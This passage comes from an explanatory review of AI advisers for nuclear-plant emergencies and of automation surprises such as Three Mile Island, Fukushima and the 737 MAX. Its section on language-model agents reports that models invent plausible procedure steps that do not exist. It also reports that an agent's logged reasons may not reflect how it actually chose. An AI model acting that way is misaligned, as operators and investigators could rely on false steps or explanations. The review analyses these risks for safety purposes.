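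EGIS collects live readings such as reactor pressure, tank level, pump status and valve positions. Kang and Lee had split each step of the written procedures into a condition and an action, and EGIS uses simple rules to compare the readings with the conditions. If the plant needs injection and a pump has not started, the task appears on the screen, grouped under the system and the safety function it belongs to. Tasks that don't apply stay hidden, and completed ones disappear. This removes a lot of reading, because 19 of the 22 steps in the first procedure are general checks and actions, many of which later procedures repeat.

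EGIS also scores six safety functions from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more danger. It uses fuzzy logic, which lets a reading belong partly to two categories, so water leaving the core at 320 °C might count as somewhat normal and somewhat high. Rules combine that temperature with the margin to boiling into a single score for core cooling. The operator can see the score worsening well before it reaches the red band, whereas an ordinary display changes colour when a measurement crosses a threshold.

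The remaining part is a map of what each piece of equipment is for. The storage tank provides water, the injection pumps move it, and together they support core cooling and coolant supply. If the flow from a pump falls, EGIS traces the effect along the map and shows which safety functions will be impaired.

All of this works by rules, which Kang and Lee chose over a neural network because an engineer can read them. The only AI in the design is a separate diagnosis module, which they assume will be reliable. They call its results supplementary, but some tasks depend on them. For example, EGIS can't show the crew which steam generator to isolate until the one with the broken tube has been identified. A wrong diagnosis could therefore put the wrong tasks on an otherwise dependable list.

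In *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations*, Kang and Lee (2024) tested an earlier version that covered only the first response and the diagnosis. That version did include a neural network built to cope with faulty sensors.

### Predicting what an action will do

Once the crew knows what is wrong, it has to decide what to do and when. Park, Jeon and Na (2025), in *AI-Based Framework for Assessing Operator Mitigation Actions During Abnormal Conditions*, trained a model at Chosun University in South Korea to predict how the plant would respond. In their example, a spray valve sticks open and lets cool water into the pressuriser, which lowers the reactor pressure. The model estimates how long the operator can wait before closing the valve.

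In the simulated cases, the water level in the pressuriser stayed fairly steady if the operator closed the valve within 20 seconds of the fault, but not after 30 seconds or more. Keeping the pressure above the low-pressure alert required a faster response. Closing the valve after five seconds was soon enough, but 20 seconds might be too late. An adviser that monitored only the water level would therefore have given the operator too much time. The prediction would also have to reach the operator almost immediately, which makes it more useful for planning and training than for responding to this fault.

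Severe accidents leave more time for forecasts. *Development of COmputerized Severe Accident Information AID for NPP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes COSAIN, a system for the technical support centre. A team from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, a private company and South Korea's nuclear operator is designing it. COSAIN tracks which pumps and valves are still available and predicts important measurements up to two hours ahead, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

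A COSAIN user can select a pump and, before anyone starts it, see one set of forecasts for signs that the strategy is working and another for possible harm. This fits how the severe accident guidelines already work. The design so far focuses on a large leak and on the guideline that applies when water leaving the core exceeds 371 °C.

Faults that no procedure covers are harder. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency has worked on AI that proposes countermeasures for unfamiliar faults. A map of equipment and purposes like the one in EGIS might help with this, whereas a network trained to pick from a list of known accidents isn't much use. If the injection pumps have failed, software can search the map for another water source with a path to the core. Kang and Lee cite a 2018 study in which Song and Gofuku used such a map to plan alternative responses to a station blackout, the loss of AC power at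 a plant. The search can find only what engineers have put in the map. It might propose the fire main to replace the empty tank, but it would warn about the missing boron only if somebody had included the chemistry.

### Language-model agents

Language models can read a procedure as it is written, so engineers don't have to turn every step into a rule first. But the models sometimes produce plausible steps that are wrong or don't exist, so recent designs add software that limits what the model can recommend.

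In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe one of the most elaborate of these systems, which they built at Tsinghua University in Beijing for a gas-cooled reactor called the HTR-PM600. A neural network identifies the event from 33 plant measurements. Other software finds the relevant procedure and maps each step to the screens and buttons the operator would use. A computer model of human memory and attention then estimates how long the operator will need, while a language model estimates how likely a mistake is. A "safety gate" combines the two estimates. If the risk of error is low, the system may help the operator move through the screens. If it is high, the system can only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for approval.

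The gate is meant to keep the operator in charge, but it doesn't measure whether the diagnosis is right. If the network has identified the wrong event and the steps for that event are easy to carry out, the calculated risk of a slip will still be low. The gate also requires human approval when the software rates the operator as overloaded, which is when the operator is least able to check a suggestion. Speed may also be a problem, because the language model's assessment can take almost 150 seconds, several times longer than the operator had to close the spray valve in the Chosun example. Xiao and colleagues list faster processing among their next tasks.

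Park and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested a narrower approach on a simulated plant fault. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks from the actions that the current step of the procedure allows. A separate program checks that the action has the right form and that the simulator can carry it out. The simulator performs accepted actions, and the log records rejected ones with the reasons. The software acts without an operator, so the experiment is more about recording an agent's choices than advising a crew.

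The check catches an instruction to start a pump that doesn't exist, but it doesn't yet confirm that an allowed action matches the purpose of the step. The team leaves that for later work. The log also stores the model's stated reason for each action, but the team doesn't assume that this reason reflects how the model made its choice. Instead, the team relies on the sequence of plant conditions and actions, and an accident investigator would be wise to do the same.

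### What the trials found

The published trials vary a great deal in what they measured.

| System and source | Simulator and scenario | Participants | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGIS, 2024 trial, Kang and Lee | Compact Nuclear Simulator; first response and diagnosis | 17 students: 8 with EGIS, 9 with paper procedures | 2 min 47 s with EGIS, 15 min 21 s on paper; task error rates of 0.56% and 2.48%; no wrong diagnoses against two |
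| EGIS, later trial, Kang and Lee | Same simulator; coolant leak through a 20 cm² break | 7 graduate students, each using both | 12 min 30 s with EGIS, 24 min 8 s on paper; no observed errors against eight |
| Action predictor, Park and colleagues at Chosun | Same simulator; 120 cases of one spray-valve fault | None | Predicted curves of pressuriser level; no figure for accuracy |
| COSAIN, Lee and colleagues | Accident-analysis code; large leak | None yet | Design only |
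| NuHF-Claw, Xiao and colleagues | HTR-PM600 full-scope simulator; shutdown procedures | Three graduate students, or six by a later passage | Predicted task times close to measured ones; no figure for the accuracy of its advice |

The EGIS results are the most useful. With EGIS, the students in the later trial finished in about half the time they took on paper, a difference very unlikely to be chance even with seven people. However, Kang and Lee left diagnosis out of the EGIS runs, assuming an AI model would already have done it, while the students had to diagnose the leak themselves when working on paper. Some of the saving therefore comes from assuming a correct AI diagnosis, which the trial didn't test. Each student also worked through the same leak twice, and Kang and Lee don't report which version came first, so practice may account for part of the gap.

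The error rates are only weak evidence that EGIS reduces mistakes. With paper, the students made eight errors in 252 tasks, and one student made five of them. With EGIS, observers saw no errors, but they could see only six tasks per student, or 42 in all. On those same six tasks, the students made two errors with paper, and a difference of two errors is too small to show much.

The 2024 trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it did include a working diagnosis model. The nine students using paper made two wrong diagnoses and the eight using EGIS made none, a difference that could easily be luck. The students found the work much easier with EGIS, but some worried that they would understand the plant less well. Kang and Lee took this concern seriously and thought it would matter more in the longer phase after the first response, when the crew has to weigh changing conditions and failing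 equipment.

In the NuHF-Claw trial, the researchers mostly tested their model of the operator by comparing its predictions with the students' mouse movements and with workload questionnaires. The paper says the system can restrain unsafe recommendations, but it reports no case in which the gate stopped one. The number of students is also unclear, though about three hours of data from sessions of 20 to 40 minutes would fit six students better than three.

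The Chosun model's developers trained it on 80% of its 120 cases and kept 10% for the final test. Those 12 cases involved the same stuck valve as the others, with different openings or delays. Success on them would show that the model can fill in gaps between examples, which is useful but much easier than handling a different fault.

### Where the advice could fail

Almost all the training data come from simulators, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to supply enough examples. Developers usually test a model on more runs from the same simulator. If the simulator gets the flow through a broken pipe slightly wrong, the model learns the mistake and the test can't reveal it. Cho and Lee list this mismatch between simulated and real plant data as one of the main barriers to using AI diagnosis in the field.

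The problem is likely to be worse for severe accidents. COSAIN's models were trained on simulations from MAAP, a computer code that calculates how an accident develops, and experts are much less certain about melting fuel than about a leaking pipe. The uncertainty range on the screen may reflect the differences between simulated accidents but not the errors common to all of them.

Real accidents may also fall outside the list of events that a model knows. Cho and Lee warn that diagnosis models can then behave unpredictably, and the usual arithmetic makes the result look more certain than it is. A typical classifier gives each accident on its list a raw score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

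*p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + ... + exp(z(n))]*

Suppose the list contains a coolant leak (score 8), a false start of injection (2), a steam-side break (1) and a broken steam generator tube (1). The formula gives the leak a probability of 99.6%. This means only that the leak fits much better than the other three, because the four probabilities add up to 100% even if the true event is something else, such as two of these faults at once.

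Newer work has reduced this problem without removing it. Kang and Lee cite a 2020 algorithm by Yang and Kim that is meant to detect accidents that weren't in its training. Cho and Lee's ranked candidates help when the scores are close, but not in the example above, where the second choice gets about 0.2%. Park and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon describe an American research system, Nearly Autonomous Management and Control, which includes a check for discrepancies in the recommendations it prepares for operators. Comparing the forecast with the plant's later behaviour could expose a wrong diagnosis, but the crew would have to wait for the two to differ, and a slow leak might not give much of a signal for several minutes.

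Researchers have made clearer progress on failed sensors than on the other limits of these systems. An ordinary diagnosis model treats a stuck gauge's reading as real, so a pressuriser level that stays high could make a leak look like a false start. In 2020, Lee, of the EGIS team, and Choi published a diagnosis system that tolerates sensor faults, and in 2023 they published one that also detects them. Cho and Lee's display would show the operator whether a reading has passed its validity check. These methods can work well when one gauge disagrees with several healthy ones. But steam and heat inside the containment can affect many gauges at once, and those gauges may then agree on a wrong reading.

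Citations and lists of permitted actions have made it easier to catch steps that a language model invents. They help less when the model recommends a real step at the wrong time, such as switching to the sump too early. Gemini 2.5 Flash is old and fairly small by the standards of late 2026, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what the best current models would do. A stronger model would probably follow a procedure better, but it would still depend on the same gauges.

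No licensed operators took part in these trials. A trained crew would probably get through the paper procedures faster than a student, which would shrink the time that EGIS saves, but it might also notice bad advice that a student would accept. Participants also worked alone, whereas a real crew has a supervisor and often a separate adviser who can question a diagnosis. Kang and Lee call for tests on more kinds of accident and for feedback from professional operators. Those tests should include runs in which the diagnosis is wrong, because the published EGIS results don't show what users do in that case.

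## What is automation surprise, and what has it done in control rooms?

Researchers call it an automation surprise when automatic equipment does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Most of the evidence on how crews cope with misleading machines comes from such surprises with ordinary automatic equipment. The standard account is a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, which drew heavily on studies of airline pilots. Reactor crews have also experienced automation surprises, two of which ended with melted fuel.

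### How automation surprises its operators

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises what pilots told the researchers about cockpit computers. Typical questions were "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A mode is a setting that determines what an input does. On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, a similar turn of a knob selected either a gentle descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees or a steep one at 3,300 feet a minute, depending on the mode. French investigators thought a mix-up of this kind was the most likely explanation for a crash near Strasbourg in 1992.

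Pilots can lose track of a mode they chose, but the computer can also change modes by itself when a measurement crosses a limit. Woods and Sarter found that surprise is most likely when an automatic system acts without having just received an instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Pilots in these studies seldom discovered the problem from the displays, although the information was often there. They usually noticed when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish the presence of data from what they call observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to interpret the data. That work grows as an emergency gets worse, so a display that is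 only awkward in normal conditions can become unusable.

Most surprises do no harm because skilled people catch them or work around them. Aviation is an imperfect guide to reactors, because an autopilot steers all the time and has many modes, whereas a reactor's protection system sits idle for months and then takes a few fixed actions. A reactor crew is more likely to be surprised by a stuck valve or a safety circuit that few people remember.

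### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why operators struggle in these situations. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more the human operator's contribution may matter. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones, and operators get less practice for them.

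An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, but one who has spent years watching a machine do it may overshoot and then overcorrect. That operator also can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the last correction was wrong. Knowing the plant's present state matters as much as skill. Bainbridge says operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

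Even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that an unskilled monitor wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

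Bainbridge argued that some failures need a reliable automatic response because they develop too quickly for people to handle. Her example was the pressurised water reactor, where some failures develop within seconds. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the plant. Her paper is a short argument that draws on scattered studies, and nuclear plants have since addressed part of the problem it describes. American crews typically spend about one week in every five or six in training, much of it on full-scale simulators. But she recognised that crews can rehearse only the faults somebody has thought of. She also thought it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover the situation.

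### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant. The presidential commission led by John Kemeny reconstructed what followed. With less heat leaving through the steam generators, the reactor pressure rose, and within a few seconds a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to release steam. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. The pressure then fell, and the valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open and the reactor began losing water through it.

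The valve's light on the control panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether electricity was reaching the device that opened the valve, so it went out when the command to open ended, even if the valve stayed open. The plant had added the light after a fault in 1978, when the same valve opened and the operators had no indication of it.

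Two minutes into the accident, low pressure triggered emergency cooling, and two pumps began delivering about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. This was the correct response to the leak. About two and a half minutes later, the crew shut one pump off and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The crew did this because the water level in the pressuriser was high and rising. The reactor vessel had no level gauge, so operators relied on the one in the pressuriser. Normally only the pressuriser contains steam, so if there is water in it, everything below must be full. Their training had stressed that they must never let the pressuriser fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure becomes very hard to control. But this leak was at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed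 liquid up towards the leak. The gauge reading, though roughly right for the pressuriser, was therefore a badly misleading guide to how much water was in the core.

Meanwhile, another fault occupied the crew. Backup pumps had started automatically to feed the steam generators, but closed valves blocked their flow for eight minutes, until an operator found them. At 5:14 a.m., the crew stopped two of the four large pumps that circulated water through the core, because steam in the water was making them vibrate. They stopped the other two at 5:41. The water then began to drop below the top of the core. At 6:22, the crew stopped the leak by closing a second valve in the same line. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested this. The leak had released some 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes by the commission's figures, over a third of the system's capacity,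 and about half the core melted.

Evidence that could have corrected the crew was available throughout. Pressure was falling while the level rose, which doesn't fit an overfull system. The pipe downstream of the relief valve read about 285 °F (140 °C), well above the 200 °F that a plant procedure gave as a sign of an open valve. The pressure gauge for the tank that collected the discharge was on a panel behind the main one. Each clue had an innocent explanation or was hard to see. The relief valve or one near it had been leaking for some time, so the operators were used to a hot pipe. More than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that logged them fell more than two and a half hours behind.

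The commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on. Less human authority would have saved the core that morning. That doesn't justify barring crews from ever turning the cooling off, because someone has to do it eventually, and sooner if it started unnecessarily. Procedures at American plants now base the decision on better evidence by having the crew first confirm that the reactor water is safely below its boiling point, which the Three Mile Island crew could not have done.

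Better information might have helped even without a new rule. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, and the crew also cut back injection as the pressuriser level rose. The reactor was at low power, and the crew identified the open valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to give its customers clear instructions about when to leave injection running. The instructions didn't reach the Three Mile Island crew, who were therefore surprised by something that others in the industry already understood.

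### The isolation condenser at Fukushima, 2011

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two cooling loops, called isolation condensers, that worked without pumps. Steam from the reactor rose into pipes that ran through a large tank of water, condensed there and flowed back down by gravity. Each loop could remove the decay heat as long as its valves were open. The seawater decision of March 12 came after this system had failed. The description here of the main events of March 11 follows the accounts of TEPCO and the Hatamura committee.

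| Time | What happened | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:46 | An earthquake trips the reactor | The crew follows its normal procedure |
| 14:52 | Rising pressure starts both condenser loops automatically | The crew sees them start |
| About 15:03 | The crew shuts both loops because the reactor is cooling faster than 55 °C an hour | The plant's rules limit the rate of cooling |
| 15:17 to 15:34 | The crew opens and closes one loop three times to control the pressure | Everything looks under control |
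| About 15:37 | Flooding from the tsunami cuts off the power, including the batteries' supply to the panels | The crew can't tell whether the condenser is running; the site emergency centre believes it is |
| About 16:45 | A level gauge works briefly and shows the water falling; a worker sees a little steam at the condenser's vent | Engineers calculate that the fuel may uncover in about an hour, but the centre still believes the condenser is running |
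| 18:18 | Some panel lights return and show two condenser valves shut; the crew opens them | The crew sees steam, but not for long |
| 18:25 | The crew closes one of the valves again, fearing that the tank has run dry | The emergency centre doesn't realise the condenser is off |
| 21:19 | A level gauge reads 20 cm above the top of the fuel | People are relieved, but the reading is false |
| About 23:50 | A gauge shows very high pressure in the containment | Superintendent Yoshida concludes that the condenser has probably not been working |

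TEPCO later calculated that the water had dropped below the top of the fuel at about 18:10 and that fuel damage began about 40 minutes later. For most of the evening, then, people based their plans on a cooling system that had stopped before the core was in danger.

The automatic part of this failure came from a circuit designed to detect a broken condenser pipe. Such a break would let radioactive steam escape, so the designers made the circuit close the valves if it detected one, and also if it lost power. Closing them is safe if a broken pipe is the main worry, but very bad if the condenser is the only cooling left. When the batteries failed, the circuit signaled the valves to close. The crew had also shut a valve on the working loop about three minutes earlier, as part of its routine, and couldn't reopen it from the panel once the power failed. Either the signal or the shut valve was enough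 to stop the cooling.

Few people on site could have worked out that the condenser had stopped. The Hatamura committee found that none of the operators on shift had ever run it in real operation. They had heard from older colleagues that it roared and released a lot of steam, so they might have recognized that a wisp at the vent was a bad sign. The falling water level was stronger evidence, because a working condenser returns its water to the reactor. The engineers who calculated when the fuel would be uncovered had nearly all the information they needed to conclude that the condenser had stopped.

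The American Nuclear Society's *Three years of available lessons from Fukushima* reports that the loss of power made it harder both to understand the plant's condition and to get water where it was needed. That combination prolonged the surprise. An aircraft crew usually finds out when the aircraft visibly behaves abnormally, but a reactor can lose its water without anyone noticing if the instrument panel has no power.

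More authority would have made little difference to the control-room crew, who did not need permission to open the valves. They needed electricity and a reliable way to tell the emergency centre what they had done at 18:25. The case for giving the machine less authority is stronger. Designers could have made the valves stay in position when power was lost, although this would have given somewhat less protection against a broken pipe.

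### H. B. Robinson, 2010

On March 28, 2010, a little before 7 p.m., an electrical cable failed at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina and started a fire. A breaker that should have isolated the fault didn't open. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this lowered the voltage to one of the three pumps that circulate water through the reactor, which caused a trip. It also cut power to two parts of the plant's electrical system.

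The reactor then cooled too quickly. Water shrinks as it cools, so the pressure fell, and the protection system started emergency injection before the operators had brought the cooling under control. The pressure and temperature readings would have shown the trend, but the operators were concentrating on the fire and dealing with malfunctioning equipment in several places.

Another automatic action at Robinson failed less noticeably. The pumps that top up the reactor's water draw on a small tank and should switch to a larger one when it runs low, but they didn't. Those pumps also send cool water to the seals on the large circulation pumps. If the seals overheat, they can leak and cause a small loss-of-coolant accident. The NRC's special inspection, *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), covered the fires, the trip, the injection and the staff's response. The inspectors also found that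 a separate malfunction had reduced cooling to the seals.

The crew went longest without understanding the original fault. The NRC reported that a second fire broke out about three and a half hours after the first. While following a procedure to restore the plant, the crew had reset part of the electrical system, which sent power back into the damaged circuit. So the breaker's failure had gone uncorrected all evening, and the operators either didn't know the fault was still connected or didn't realise what the reset would do. They declared an alert at about 11 p.m. and ended it at 1:34 a.m., and nobody was hurt.

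Eurasia Review's *Oversight At South Carolina Nuclear Plant Increased By NRC* lists the regulator's later findings, including inadequate training on the pump seals and a failure to follow required procedures after the trip. Bainbridge would have recognised these problems. The crew already had all the authority it could use. During the cooldown, the plant was safer because the protection system acted without needing anyone's attention. Before the second fire, a device that prevented the reconnection of a faulty circuit would have helped more than giving the crew further discretion.

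Robinson qualifies the lesson of Three Mile Island, because a rule to always follow the automation, or always distrust it, would have been wrong at one of the two plants. Low pressure started injection at both. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor was leaking and needed the water. At Robinson in 2010, the pressure had fallen mainly because the reactor was cooling too fast, and the crew would eventually have to turn injection off.

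### Digital controls

These events mostly involved old-fashioned wiring and relays. Digital controls can also surprise operators when problems spread through data connections. In August 2006, the controllers for two water-circulation pumps at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama stopped responding, which the NRC attributed to excessive traffic on the plant's computer network. The pumps stopped, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. The crew recognised that the situation was unsafe without needing to know the cause, and they had a simple way to put the plant in a safer state.

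A 2008 event at the Hatch plant in Georgia is closer to the way AI tools are now entering plants. The Washington Post reported that an engineer installed an update on an office-network computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data. When the computer restarted, it reset matching data on the plant's control system, and automatic equipment treated the missing values as a fall in water level and shut the reactor down. The engineer believed the computer only received information. A diagram of the data connections could have shown him his mistake, but the control-room crew had no reason to look for one. More authority would not have helped the crew, and the automatic shutdown was unnecessary but harmless.

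### The 737 MAX and a taxonomy of failure

Designers sometimes hide automation on purpose. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning to the nuclear industry. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft climbing too steeply. MCAS was meant to make the new model feel like the old one, and pilots weren't supposed to notice it. Boeing left it out of the crew manual and the conversion training. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensors set it off on two flights, the pilots fought a system they didn't understand, and 346 people died.

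Boeing had considered a warning light for MCAS failures. It had also recorded in meeting minutes that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation can work unseen. Stability control in cars works silently and saves many lives, and a crew that had to track every automatic action would be overloaded. But they object that Boeing chose to hide MCAS on the assumption that no human would ever need to step in.

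That assumption was weak partly because the pilots couldn't see the reading that would have exposed the fault. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that the sensor indicated a dangerously steep angle from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Anyone watching both would have suspected the sensor, but the angle wasn't on the pilots' instruments. Boeing had expected pilots to use an existing checklist for runaway controls, but the same fault set off a string of other alarms, and the pilots were already busy with those when MCAS acted.

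In their 2023 paper *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy that, as van Paassen and colleagues summarise it, has three kinds of automation failure. An elementary failure is a fault in one part of the automation. A systemic failure comes from the way several pieces of equipment or logic affect one another. The third kind is a breakdown between the machine and its users. Slips and misconceptions by people and organisations go in a separate category.

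The scheme is useful for analyzing the reactor events because it keeps the analyst from blaming a single broken part. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was an elementary failure. If the indicator light had shown the valve's true position, the crew might have closed the line within minutes. The condenser valves at Fukushima were a systemic failure, because the circuit worked as designed when it lost power.

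However, Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, objects that the taxonomy's categories overlap and that the choice of label can steer blame. If operators don't know a system because their training was poor, the taxonomy counts this as a human or organisational slip, but a confusing interface may have made so much training necessary. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* makes a similar point about MCAS, which pilots misunderstood because of what Boeing had left out. The objection seems right. The crew's decision to cut injection at Three Mile Island would count as a human slip, but the training, the missing vessel gauge and the unshared warning from Davis-Besse all led up to it. Chiou proposes giving one event several labels, so that the people responsible for each part have to meet. An investigator could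 do this and still use the taxonomy.

### When the machine only advises

An AI system that only advises can't close a condenser or push an aircraft's nose down, so it can't surprise operators by acting on its own. If a pump stops on its advice, an operator stopped it, so at least one person in the room knows, and somebody could have refused beforehand. The existing automatic equipment can still surprise operators as much as before, though, and the advice may be wrong about what that equipment has done.

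The problem of false beliefs applies almost unchanged to AI advisers. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system started the right pumps, and operators reduced their flow because they misunderstood the state of the reactor. An AI adviser that relied on the indicator light for the valve's position and gave most weight to the pressuriser level would have given operators the same wrong diagnosis with more confidence. One that also used the discharge pipe's temperature, the drain tank's pressure and the boiling point of the reactor water could have identified the leak within minutes. Which kind a plant gets depends on what its engineers connect to the software and how they test it. At Fukushima, the danger would have been an adviser that kept using the last good data from before the flood and still counted the condenser as available.

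Software that only gives advice can have something like hidden modes too. A program may drop a suspect gauge from its calculation, or a supplier may install a new version between two shifts, without any change on the screen. A crew that has come to expect a warning about a falling water level may also stop looking at the level itself. If a failed sensor then prevents the warning, they see nothing to correct them. Feedback about the software's own condition therefore matters, however good its recommendations are.

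Robinson is the best case for having such a system. While the fire absorbed the crew's attention, even a fairly simple program could have kept track of the cooling rate, the water supply to the topping-up pumps and the breaker that hadn't opened, and shown the crew the most urgent of them. But the warning would have arrived among many others, when the operators had the least attention to spare for judging it.

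Bainbridge also thought that operators who follow advice respond more slowly and less smoothly than those who work out the sequence themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. Some of the students in Kang and Lee's trial similarly worried about understanding the plant less well. Bainbridge added that if an operator merely carries out a computer's instructions, the plant might as well connect the computer to something more reliable than a person. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to keep a human in the loop, because the operator adds safety only by sometimes rejecting the advice.

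People may also find it harder to say no to something they regard as intelligent. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams flew a simulated drone to take photographs. When part of a display failed, the participants worked around it by passing the missing information to one another. They also believed that one teammate was an autonomous system, though it was really a researcher playing the part. When that teammate failed, they could succeed only by repeating their request until it complied, and many gave up and went on to the next target. Some decided that the mistake must be their own because the AI ought to know the task better. The participants were new to the work, and a senior operator with years at the same plant should be harder to intimidate. But that operator may never have seen a real loss-of-coolant accident, and could easily assume that the software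 had been trained on thousands.

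## Do operators trust machine advice too much or too little?

Operators can trust machine advice too much or too little. In experiments, pilots and doctors have followed wrong machine advice even when they had enough evidence to reject it. People also ignore correct advice, though the experiments described here measure this only indirectly. The answer is less certain for reactor crews, because in the most disputed control-room experiment the procedure software worked properly while a valve elsewhere in the plant got stuck.

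### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an operator's readiness to act on advice. The software's trustworthiness depends on how often its advice is right in the situation at hand and whether the crew gets a warning when it is likely to be wrong. A plant can raise trust with a polished screen or a week of good simulator results without making the software more accurate, so a survey showing that operators trust the software is not evidence that it is trustworthy.

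*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the common terms "misuse" for relying on an aid that does worse than the person would alone and "disuse" for ignoring one that does better. These definitions compare average performance, but during a leak the crew has to judge one piece of advice, and an adviser that does better than the crew on average will still sometimes be wrong.

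Trusting machine advice less improves safety only if the crew can tell good advice from bad. Suppose the software diagnoses 95 out of 100 simulated accidents correctly. A crew that always follows it gets 95 right. A more sceptical crew corrects three of the five wrong diagnoses but rejects six correct ones, so it gets only 92 right. If it had rejected just one correct diagnosis, it would have got 97.

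This count gives every mistake equal weight, but wrongly stopping emergency injection is more dangerous than wrongly continuing it. A crew should therefore be much more willing to reject advice to stop injection than advice to continue it, even if that means rejecting some good advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, an operator might never check a failed injection pump because the software didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. An operator might accept the software's advice that a false signal started injection, even though reactor pressure is still falling. Stein, of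 the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, is mainly concerned with AI that helps regulators review safety documents. His evidence comes largely from faster-paced work in cockpits and hospitals.

### The lumberjack effect

Much of the research on automation and human error concerns a claim called the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 earlier experiments. They concluded that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people's performance worse when the automation fails. They also found that people with more automation had less situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening and what was likely to happen next.

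The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does. With emergency procedures, the lowest degree might be a page on a screen. More automated software finds the readings for each step, and at a higher degree it can also judge whether the plant meets the step's conditions. At the highest degree, the software carries out a series of steps once an operator authorises them. The lumberjack effect is plausible for the reasons Bainbridge gave in 1983, since an operator who hasn't been working the process, whom researchers call "out of the loop", has to catch up before taking it over.

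The 18 experiments covered very different tasks, so Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings instead of raw scores. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. With the usual correction for ties, the formula is:

*tau = (A − D) / √(P × Q)*

Here *A* is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number that are in opposite orders. *P* is the number of pairs that don't tie on automation, and *Q* is the number that don't tie on the result. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do significantly worse with the highest than with the other two, which tie. Then *tau* is −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.816.

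The drawback is that a difference too small to be statistically significant counts as a tie. An experiment with few participants may miss a real effect and score zero, just like an experiment with no effect to find.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who also wrote the taxonomy of automation failure described earlier, objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They doubt that researchers can learn much about a control room from students with a few hours' training. Of the four experiments with other participants, only Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of air traffic controllers has a score for performance after the automation failed, and that score is zero.

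Despite that zero, the 20 experienced controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without one. The difference was in the direction expected from the lumberjack effect, though it could easily have been chance (p = 0.14). The meta-analysis therefore doesn't establish that professionals suffer from the effect, but its critics can't use those four experiments to rule it out.

Studies of nuclear control rooms give more support to the claim about routine work. Researchers working for the NRC watched crews in full-scope training simulations and found that computerised procedures, an advanced alarm system and graphic displays generally helped the crews and reduced their workload. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of automation on a simulated steam generator task and found the best combined results with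 two high degrees, "consensual operation" and "high automation". Kang and Lee's students also finished much faster with automated procedures. These results support the use of automation when it works, but they don't show what happens when it fails.

### The reactor experiments

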